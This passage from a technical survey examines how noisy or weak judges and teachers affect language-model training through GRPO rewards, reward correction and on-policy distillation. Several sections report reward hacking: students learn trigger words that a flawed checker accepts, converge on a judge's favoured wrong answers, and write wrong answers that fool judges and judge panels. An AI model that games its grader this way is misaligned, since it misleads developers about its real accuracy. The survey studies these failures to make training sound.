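| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37% | 99% | 41% | 0.41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% | 0.28 |

A weak prover can check solutions it could not have found. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b proved almost nothing, but its verdicts were still informative. If it had been limited to problems it could solve, its J would have been about 0.06 at most. Its score is also conservative, because the researchers credited a verdict only if the judge's explanation fit the experts' analysis as well.

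For the strongest prover, the answer is no, at least on these problems. GPT-5.5 proved more of them than any other model but had the lowest J in the table, mostly because it was too strict. Across the full benchmark of 888 proofs, almost all of its wrongful rejections were for conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or notation that the experts had accepted. Counting only verdicts, its J on the full benchmark was about 0.52, against 0.34 for gpt-oss-120b. The 31 problems are a small sample, so GPT-5.5's low score on them may be partly bad luck.

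Across all 11 models, proving ability correlated strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) but only weakly with the overall judging score (0.21), which counts both accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones as errors. Better provers were stricter judges, so they caught more errors but also rejected more valid proofs. Proving ability also did not guarantee that a judge would catch a particular kind of error. Faulty reasoning and incomplete arguments made up about 30% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs, but 88% of the invalid proofs it accepted.

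Training can widen the gap between judging and solving. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which proved only 22% of the 31 problems, on about 2,000 expert annotations and a further 1,200 corrected proofs. They accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. On 94 proofs held back from training, this judge accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones, for a J of 0.64. GPT-5.5 had a J of 0.43 on the same proofs. However, the training data included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so the model may have learned the common errors in proofs of those problems and may do less well on new problems.

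The choice of proofs also affects all of these numbers. The researchers kept proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed and dropped those that were trivial to judge. An ordinary collection of student proofs would contain more easy cases, so judges would probably score higher on it.

### Proofs at the edge of research

Research mathematics is the clearest test because leading models fail many of the problems. In the First Proof project, mathematicians pose questions from their own research and grade the models' proofs themselves. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one false intermediate claim can make everything after it unsound, even though each later step looks fine.

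*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned some of these proofs into a benchmark for judges. No leading model could solve the problems when the project released them. Excluding one system whose proofs were full of errors left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The flawed proofs are enough to test whether a judge finds errors, but three correct proofs are too few to estimate how often it rejects correct ones.

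*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a slightly larger test on 21 proofs that experts had judged, 10 of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10. The two it missed presented false mathematical facts, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking form. A stricter method treated each step as unproven until the model could trace it to the assumptions or to known results. It caught all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones.

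This gives a J of 0.73, which is high for problems at this level, although a sample of 21 leaves a wide margin of error. The stricter method succeeded because the judge accepted only what it could confirm. This keeps a judge from passing errors outside its knowledge just because it can't fault them, but it will also reject some correct work it doesn't understand.

### What a problem has to supply

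A model can check a solution it could not have found when a correct answer can come with a finite justification that the model can test piece by piece, and when passing every test guarantees the claim. A problem meets this condition if the judge, given the correct answer and the best justification anyone could write, could confirm the answer using only operations it performs reliably, such as arithmetic or running a proof checker. How often the judge can solve the problem itself then hardly matters. Otherwise, the judge has to take something on trust, and its verdict is only as reliable as its knowledge of that point.

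The form of the answer matters as much as the subject. "The Jacobian conjecture is false" is hard to check on its own but easy to check with the counterexample attached. A developer can therefore ask the student to include a certificate with its answer, such as factors, a counterexample, a program that runs or a formal proof. If the judge accepts only answers with a valid certificate, its FPR is 0, and its J equals the share of correct answers for which the student supplied one. A rejection then means only that the answer lacked a valid certificate, so training that treats every rejected answer as wrong will punish some correct ones.

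Ordinary written reasoning only partly meets the condition, because a step may rest on facts the judge doesn't know or omit something the judge would have to reconstruct. The relevant measure is then how well the judge separates valid from invalid arguments about problems of the same kind and difficulty. The judge's own pass rate on such problems predicts this only loosely.

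## What does a student learn from a judge that is often wrong?

A student can learn right answers from a judge that is often wrong, as long as the judge's errors are scattered at random. If the judge makes the same errors every time, the student may learn those errors instead. Most experiments cover only the first case, because researchers usually simulate a bad judge by flipping some correct verdicts at random. A judge working beyond its competence is probably closer to the second case, since wrong answers to a hard problem tend to be the same.

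### From verdicts to training

The usual method for training on verdicts is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the student writes a group of answers, often eight, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

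If the judge accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is 0 and the student learns nothing from the problem.

### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Rad and colleagues worked out what this procedure does when the verdicts contain errors. Let $w$ be the probability that the student's answer to a problem is wrong. In the simplest version of their analysis, with very large groups, it changes during training according to

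$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,[w(1-w)]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

On average, a correct answer earns a reward equal to the judge's true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong answer earns one equal to the judge's false positive rate (FPR). GRPO subtracts the same group average from both, so the gap between them stays at TPR minus FPR, or J. All the other factors in the equation are positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. When J is 0, training on average does neither.

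The size of J affects how fast the student learns. Rad and colleagues estimate that a student needs roughly twice as many training steps with a judge whose J is 0.5 as with a perfect judge. They predict that the student will eventually reach the same result, because $w$ falls towards 0 for any positive J.

A student learns hard problems slowly even with a perfect judge. If it gets a problem wrong 95% of the time, it improves about 12 times more slowly than if it gets the problem wrong half the time. If it never finds the right answer, its error rate $w$ stays at 1, because there is no correct answer to reward.

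Many training recipes also include a KL penalty, which discourages the student from moving far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, $w$ settles between 0 and its starting value when J is positive, and between its starting value and 1 when J is negative. A noisy judge then lowers the student's final accuracy as well as slowing its learning.

Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Python programming, without the KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 problems and randomly flipped the test programs' verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

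| J | TPR | FPR | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

The boundary at 0 is clear, since a J of −0.1 was enough to destroy nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that longer answers contributed to this collapse. A failing model may write answers that hit the length limit and get no reward even when they are on the right track, which lowers the effective J further. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't confirm that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones.

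The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because the equation also divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards. When 87% of answers are wrong, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 for a judge that never accepts a wrong answer and 0.44 for one that accepts 70% of them. The smaller $\sigma$ gives larger advantages, so the strict judge should teach more than twice as fast at first. The real benefit is smaller, because a judge this strict would reject all eight answers about three times in four. Still, when the student is mostly wrong, accepting wrong answers seems to do more damage than rejecting right ones.

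### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 basic Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each group of answers had a fixed probability of having all its test results flipped, which lowered TPR and raised FPR by the same amount. Without noise, the average score on 90 held-out problems was 0.89. It stayed within one percentage point of that when they flipped up to 20% of groups (J = 0.6) and within about two points at 30% (J = 0.4), then dropped substantially at 40%. These are averages over a few runs, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

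Flipping every verdict in a group is a mild kind of noise. It reverses every advantage exactly, so if 20% of groups are flipped, the average update still points the right way, at 60% of its normal size. Flipping verdicts on individual answers scrambles the comparisons within a group. At a 10% flip rate, individual flips lowered the best score by about four points, compared with one point for whole-group flips.

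Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but they point out that this can't show which error does more harm. For each group of answers, they decided at random whether to flip the rewards of all the correct ones, and separately whether to flip the rewards of all the wrong ones. Either flip alone gave every answer the same reward, so the student learned nothing from that group.

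Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found similar tolerance, with exceptions. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems when the rewards on 40% of the questions were flipped, and reached 76% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

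Experiments on Qwen models may understate the harm of noisy rewards. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. In another experiment, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same mathematics set by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had seen many of the test problems before. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's improvement under a noisy judge may not come from the judge's feedback.

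### Tests that always accept the same wrong programs

Unlike injected noise, which changes from one attempt to the next, a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such repeated errors on training in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses fixed in advance. One group of models trained on 250 Python tasks with the original tests, about three per task, and the other trained on the same tasks with about a hundred newer tests per task. The main model was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with five runs per group.

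The weak tests gave 8.4 points more reward than the stronger tests during training. When the stronger tests scored both groups on held-out tasks, the models trained on weak tests were only 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence limit on this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin that Zhang had set in advance.

A check of all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the newer tests found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty new tests. The wrong programs clustered in certain tasks, which Zhang could identify before training by sampling solutions from the untrained model. On these tasks, 46% of rewarded answers failed the newer tests, compared with 2% on the others. That share did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching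 the models to look for new ones.

This is reassuring about ordinary test suites, but the models were small and trained for only 400 steps. The main comparison also used held-out tasks, so it could detect only damage that carries over to new problems. If a model learned a wrong program for one training task, its score on the held-out tasks would not drop.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, it is possible to adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do so. The *backward correction* replaces the reward $r$ with

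$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers (TPR = 0.8) and 10% of wrong ones (FPR = 0.1), J is the difference, 0.7. The corrected reward is then 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. On average, correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, as they would with a perfect judge. But dividing by a small J magnifies the randomness in individual verdicts, and the correction requires knowing both error rates.

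The *forward correction* requires no division and needs only the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, here 0.2. Accepted answers get a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones a weight of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. These weights average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the student moves away from wrong answers.

Both methods have to act after GRPO's rescaling, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the backward correction completely.

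Cai and colleagues tried the forward correction with a rule-based checker that compares answers with a key. Such checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 for 1/3. During training, a small language model rechecked a random sample of the rejected answers to keep a running estimate of the checker's error rate. The table shows average pass rates on six mathematics benchmarks.

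| Student | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Corrected checker | Language model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 43.1 | 29.6 |

The correction added between one and three points. Its derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, but it still worked well when Cai and colleagues violated this assumption by making errors more common for certain answer formats. The correction requires a positive J. It also treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be accepted, whereas a judge with misconceptions would accept some wrong answers more often than others.

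### Why random errors are the easy case

A judge's error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on something else about the question or answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a student can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

In one experiment, two small models were trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and an exact checker raised their accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. One deliberately flawed version of the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The student learned to start its answers with that word, but its working remained mostly correct. Once every answer earned a reward, the student had nothing left to learn from, so it stopped improving early.

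In another version, the trigger was "python". The student learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an invented output, and its performance collapsed. In their review, Gupta and Joshi report pass rates of 64% for "Certainly", 0.6% for "python" and 86% for the exact checker.

The outcome depended largely on how often the untrained student already used the trigger and whether its answers with the trigger were better or worse than the rest. The checker's overall error rate predicted it poorly. Suppose only one wrong answer in twenty contains the trigger word and the checker makes no other mistakes. Its FPR is then 0.05 and its J is 0.95, as good as an excellent judge's. But if the student starts using the word in every answer, the checker accepts every wrong answer and its J falls to 0.

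This is consistent with the equation from Rad and colleagues, which gives the direction at each moment for the J at that moment. They mention that error rates may drift during training, but held the rates fixed in their experiments. When the errors are systematic, J depends on which wrong answers the student gives, and training changes those answers.

A further experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows that a more accurate checker can give worse results. When the checker accepted wrong sums close to the true value on either side, the student's progress stalled. When it accepted near misses on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers but the student did worse, apparently because the checker pushed the student to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

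Systematic rejections did less harm in these experiments because the students learned to avoid them. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen began answering in Chinese and then improved normally.

### When the judge rewards its own answer

A judge that solves the problem and compares answers makes systematic errors of a simple kind. If it solves the problem afresh for each verdict, the average reward for an answer $a$ is the probability that the judge would give that answer itself:

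$$R(a) = \Pr[\text{the judge's own answer is } a].$$

The student earns the most by always giving the judge's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

This illustration uses invented numbers. A judge gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The other 25% of its answers are ones the student never gives. At the start, 20% of the student's answers are correct, 5% are the judge's most common wrong answer, and 75% are other wrong answers. The judge accepts 30% of the correct answers and only about 3% of the wrong ones, so J starts at 0.27, and anyone who measured it would conclude that training is safe.

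Suppose that each training step multiplies an answer's share by $e^{0.1R}$ and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Step | Correct answer | Judge's favourite wrong answer | Other wrong answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 42% | 22% | 35% | 0.13 |
| 75 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 43% | 49% | 8% | −0.09 |
| 200 | 17% | 83% | under 1% | −0.15 |

At first the student mostly replaces wrong answers other than the one the judge rewards most, and its accuracy more than doubles. Meanwhile, that wrong answer's share grows even faster than the correct answer's, because it earns 0.45 instead of 0.30. Accuracy peaks when J reaches 0, then falls. The judge hasn't changed, but the student's wrong answers have become the ones it accepts. A developer who stopped training at step 50 would report that the judge worked.

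GRPO's updates differ from this rule. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, answers that are already common grow faster, which would give the correct answer an early advantage and could delay the reversal for a long time. The reversal might never happen if the student stopped producing the favoured wrong answer before training could reinforce it.

The same effect can also help the student. If the judge is right only 30% of the time but gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the correct answer earns the highest reward. The student can then approach 100% accuracy on a problem that the judge usually gets wrong.

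Something like the harmful case has occurred when researchers used the student's own most common answer as the answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi, in one study only 37% of these keys were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In a third, the student's accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%. This arrangement is less stable than a fixed judge because the key changes with the student.

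Answer keys that are fixed but wrong also reduce accuracy. One study in the review replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The forward correction failed on these keys even with the true error rates.

### What happens with real model judges

Fewer experiments have used the verdicts of actual models as the reward. Plesner and colleagues had two models predict whether a program would pass its tests. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the student's best score was 0.87, close to the 0.90 it reached with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion, the student's score peaked at 0.70 early in training, then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run.

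In Cai and colleagues' table, every student did worse when rewarded by a language model's verdicts than by the rule-based checker, and Llama-3.2-3B ended up less accurate than before training. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates from the same study that give a language model a J of about 0.5 on one mathematics set. If the judge used in training had a similar J, random errors would have slowed Llama's learning but not made it less accurate.

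*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from 814 training runs. Two student models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

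When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the student mostly memorised that answer for that question. Judges accepted their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions. An artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen without any pattern. After training, it accepted about 84% of its student's wrong answers to training questions but still only 35% on new ones. This fits Zhang's finding that leaky tests barely affected held-out tasks.

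Students did pick up a judge's errors about a whole kind of question. At their normal setting, judges accepted too many answers, and one taught its students to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. A strict Qwen3.5-9B judge then rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, the Llama student refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before, including Rome for the Roman Empire, although none of these questions had appeared in training. It still named present-day capitals.

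To show that those twelve verdicts were responsible, the researchers copied a judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of unseen questions about the capitals of former states when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges doubted the same answers.

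The Llama student retained the knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in about 94% of the cases where it had refused to answer.

Students trained with an answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, gained only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions from the grader's knowledge. A student rewarded for giving its own most common answer scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of one trained with the answer key. This method avoided the collapse seen elsewhere, probably because Yue and Vance fixed the most common answers before training, used them only where at least 20 of 32 attempts agreed, and kept the student close to its original behaviour.

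These were questions of fact, where a student can't reason its way to an answer it doesn't know. Training on reasoning problems may carry over more to new problems, whether it helps or hurts.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a student can also learn to write wrong answers that a judge is more likely to accept. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school-level word problems without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without an answer key and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20% and J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with an exact check of the answers, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

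Larger Qwen models and judges from the Llama and Gemma families, none of which were used in the training, also accepted the new wrong answers more often than the old ones. Even a panel that accepted an answer only when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accepted it let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

Better judges limit how much students exploit their errors but may not prevent it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds, across 12 pairs of judge and student, that students exploit a judge less deeply when it is more accurate, but 12 pairs are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead over the student. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, on open-ended tasks, judges that reasoned at length trained much better students than judges that did not, as scored by a stronger model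 used as the standard. But the students earned those scores partly by writing outputs that fooled the stronger model too.

In Zhou's experiment, the most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the student's. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%, and the share stayed near zero when the judge's verdicts were used as the reward. The remedy worked because the judge, given room to reason, solved about 93% of the problems the student had got wrong. For any judge that solves the problem and compares answers, the only guaranteed limit on the share of wrong answers it accepts is its own failure rate on those problems, so the remedy guarantees almost nothing if the judge fails 90% of them.

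## What goes wrong when a teacher guides a student through a problem it fails?

On-policy distillation (OPD) trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities even on problems the teacher usually gets wrong, which moves the student towards a solver that usually fails. There is little direct evidence of harm, partly because teachers and students mostly fail the same problems, and partly because ordinary distillation may depend less on the teacher's choices than one might expect. The harm is clearest in a method where the teacher also writes part of the text.

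### How the update works

Once the student has written a complete solution, the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token, given the problem and everything before it. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher found more probable than the student did, and lowers the rest. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *DiffGate*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_T(y_t \mid c_t)}\right].$$

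Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the $n$ tokens in the solution, $c_t$ is the problem plus all earlier tokens, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign. The average runs over problems and over the student's own solutions. The push on each token is the same log ratio turned upside down:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t).$$

$A_t$ plays the role of the advantage in GRPO, where the verdict on an answer determines the direction of the push, which is the same for every token. Neither of these two formulas contains a reward or the correct answer $y^*(x)$, which appeared in the formula for a pass rate.

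Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Suppose also that the student remembers to subtract the 6 in half of its attempts, but the teacher does so in only 5%.

| Token the student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push ($A_t$) |
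|---|---|---|---|
| "−" after "33 + 20" (right) | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| "6" after "33 + 20 −" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "=" after "33 + 20" (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.64 |
| "53" after "33 + 20 =" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Training makes the right step rarer and the wrong one more common. Once the student has written the minus sign, the teacher has no trouble with the rest, but that doesn't undo the harm to the update. If the loss fell to zero, the student would write every solution with the same probability as the teacher, so its pass rate on each problem would match the teacher's. On this problem, it would fall from about 50% to about 5%.

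The size of the gap between teacher and student doesn't show whether a solution is right, either. Tiwari and colleagues measured the average gap between a distilled student with 1.7 billion parameters and its 8-billion-parameter teacher, both Qwen3 models. On one set of mathematics problems, the gap was 0.150 for correct solutions and 0.148 for wrong ones. Using the gap to guess which of two solutions was wrong would have worked 50% of the time on that set, 49% on a second mathematics set and 60% on programming problems. The largest gaps often fell on ordinary words or variable names rather than on the step where the reasoning failed.

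### What reverse KL rewards

Averaged over the tokens the student might write next, the log ratio in the loss is the *reverse KL divergence*. With $q$ for the student's probabilities and $p$ for the teacher's, it is

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

Reverse KL penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little. It barely penalizes the student for ignoring an option to which the teacher gives substantial probability, because an option whose student probability $q$ is near 0 adds almost nothing to the sum. Forward KL swaps the two models, so it heavily penalizes the student for ignoring such an option.

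Both divergences are lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, but they can rank imperfect students differently. Suppose a teacher uses method A 60% of the time, method B 39.9% and method C 0.1%. One student always uses A, and another uses each method a third of the time.

| Student | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.51 | Infinite |
| A, B and C equally | 1.68 | 0.42 |

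Minimizing reverse KL leads the student to settle on the teacher's most likely method. If that method is wrong, the student never solves the problem, even though the teacher sometimes does by using a different one.

The push on individual tokens is also lopsided. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) compares the two divergences through $r$, the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's. Forward KL gives a push of $r - 1$ and reverse KL a push of $\log r$, which always have the same sign but differ in size. When the teacher's probability is a hundredth of the student's, forward KL pushes the token down by 0.99 and reverse KL by 4.6. When it is ten times the student's, forward KL pushes the token up by 9 and reverse KL by 2.3.

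Reverse KL is therefore better at removing the student's habits than at giving it new ones. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) reports this effect in training. The paper calls a position a *fork* if the student's most probable next token differs from the teacher's. To save time, its implementation, like many others, computed the loss over only the student's 16 most probable tokens. After training, the student had adopted the teacher's choice at 37.0% of the forks where that choice was among the 16, and at 14.6% of the forks where it wasn't. A teacher has difficulty passing on a good step that the student would never take on its own, but a mistaken teacher can easily suppress a good step the student already takes.

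### Teachers are weakest where students fail

Teachers are also least able to help on the problems where a student most needs it. Tiwari and colleagues sorted 994 programming problems not used in training by how many of 16 attempts each untrained student got right. They then checked whether the teacher, Qwen3-8B, solved each problem at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16).

| Student's correct attempts | Problems, 0.6B student | Teacher's pass@16 | Problems, 1.7B student | Teacher's pass@16 |
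|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 616 | 50% | 515 | 42% |
| 1–4 | 140 | 96% | 109 | 94% |
| 5–11 | 132 | 98% | 67 | 96% |
| 12–16 | 106 | 98% | 303 | 98% |

More than 90% of the teacher's failures are in the top row. Pass@16 is a generous test, since a model that solves a problem in only 5% of attempts would pass it 56% of the time. The teacher's typical solution may therefore be wrong on many of the problems counted as solved.

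Some of this is unavoidable, because a problem that defeats one model tends to be hard for others. But it means that a method which concentrates the teacher's help on the student's failures also concentrates it where the teacher is least reliable. DiffGate is such a method. The student writes 16 solutions to each training problem, a checker marks them, and the push on each token becomes

$$A^{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,(1-s)(1-R)\cdot 2\tanh(A_t/2),$$

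where $s$ is the share of the 16 solutions that are correct, $R$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ sets the teacher's overall weight. Correct solutions get no teacher pressure. Wrong ones get the most when all 16 have failed, which is when GRPO alone teaches nothing. The last factor keeps the teacher's push between −2 and 2, because the largest raw log ratios early in training were between 6 and 15.

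Compared with GRPO alone, DiffGate raised average accuracy on programming problems by 1.7 points for the smaller student and 1.8 for the larger, but lowered it on mathematics by 0.5 and 0.3. On programming problems that the untrained student had never solved, the larger student averaged 1.42 correct attempts out of 16 with DiffGate and 0.90 with GRPO, while the smaller one averaged 0.79 and 0.86. So a teacher that fails at least half of these problems can still improve a student's results on them overall, perhaps by teaching habits that carry over from other problems. DiffGate's weighting depends on the student's failures but not the teacher's, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest adding a running estimate of the teacher's reliability.

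### Correcting the student token by token

An average over hard problems combines problems the teacher can solve with ones it can't. Li and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They intervened while the student, Qwen3-1.7B, was writing, without training it. Whenever the student was about to write a token to which a 4-billion-parameter teacher assigned a low probability, and the two models' first choices differed, they substituted the teacher's first choice and let the student continue.

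On ten problems that the teacher always solved and the student always failed, substituting a single token in a failed attempt raised the chance of success by only 1.4 points over letting the student try again from the same place. On 200 randomly chosen mathematics problems, the student's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 71.0% with about 200 substitutions per solution, compared with 76.9% for the teacher on its own.

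The table splits the 71.0% by which model had solved the problem at least once in four attempts. There are four solutions per problem.

| Who solved the problem | Solutions | Student alone | Student with substitutions | Teacher alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher | 308 | 6.5% | 66.6% | 82.1% |
| Both | 388 | 50.5% | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| Neither | 88 | 3.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Only the student | 16 | 31.2% | 18.8% | 0% |

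The teacher's tokens made the student less accurate only on problems that the student could solve and the teacher couldn't. This is the expected pattern, but that group has only four problems, and correct solutions fell from five to three. The teacher may be able to solve some of the four, since a teacher with a pass rate of 0.3 fails four attempts in a row about a quarter of the time. The sorting is also noisy for the student, whose accuracy is above zero even on problems it supposedly couldn't solve, apparently because the sorting and the scoring used different attempts.

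In the same row, substitution lost two correct solutions but gained about 185 on problems that only the teacher had solved, so overall accuracy would hide the loss. The share of problems that only the student had solved was 2% here. It depends on the two models and the subject, and it should grow as the student catches up with the teacher.

On the problems that neither model solved, substitution raised the number of correct solutions from three to nine out of 88. The teacher may therefore have improved some of the student's attempts even though all of its own failed. The increase could also be luck, and a stricter setting with fewer substitutions produced only four correct solutions.

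None of this directly shows what training would do. Substitution forces the teacher's choice at each selected fork, while OPD only shifts the student's probabilities. In training, a change learned on one problem also affects the student's work on others.

### Prefix failure

So far, the teacher's competence has meant its ability to solve a problem from the beginning. In OPD, the teacher evaluates text that the student has already written, which may contain a mistake. Suppose the student in the counting example writes that there are 25 multiples of 5. A good teacher gives "25" a low probability, so its signal strongly discourages that token. But the student then continues with 33 + 25 − 6 = 52, and each of those tokens follows sensibly from the text before it. Unless the teacher predicts that the student will stop and correct itself, it will give all of those tokens a high probability, and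 its signal will favour finishing the wrong solution.

Wang and colleagues use the term *prefix failure* for a teacher's declining ability to finish a problem correctly as the student's text gets longer. They cut off Qwen3 models' solutions at various lengths and had the teacher complete them. The teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the prefixes of wrong solutions got longer, but stayed about the same or rose with longer prefixes of correct ones.

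In this method, called *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model as the student but, unlike most teachers, sees a reference solution in its prompt. Even with the solution, it apparently followed the student's mistakes. The comparison is somewhat confounded, since only long solutions have long prefixes, and those solutions may come from harder problems.

Li and colleagues report figures for a separate, larger teacher. They took the 40 failed attempts on the ten problems that the teacher always solved and the student never did, and had each model continue from the forks in those attempts.

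| Position in the failed attempt | Teacher finishes correctly | Student finishes correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 94% | 16% |
| Second fifth | 95% | 15% |
| Third fifth | 92% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 91% | 7% |
| Last fifth | 75% | 5% |

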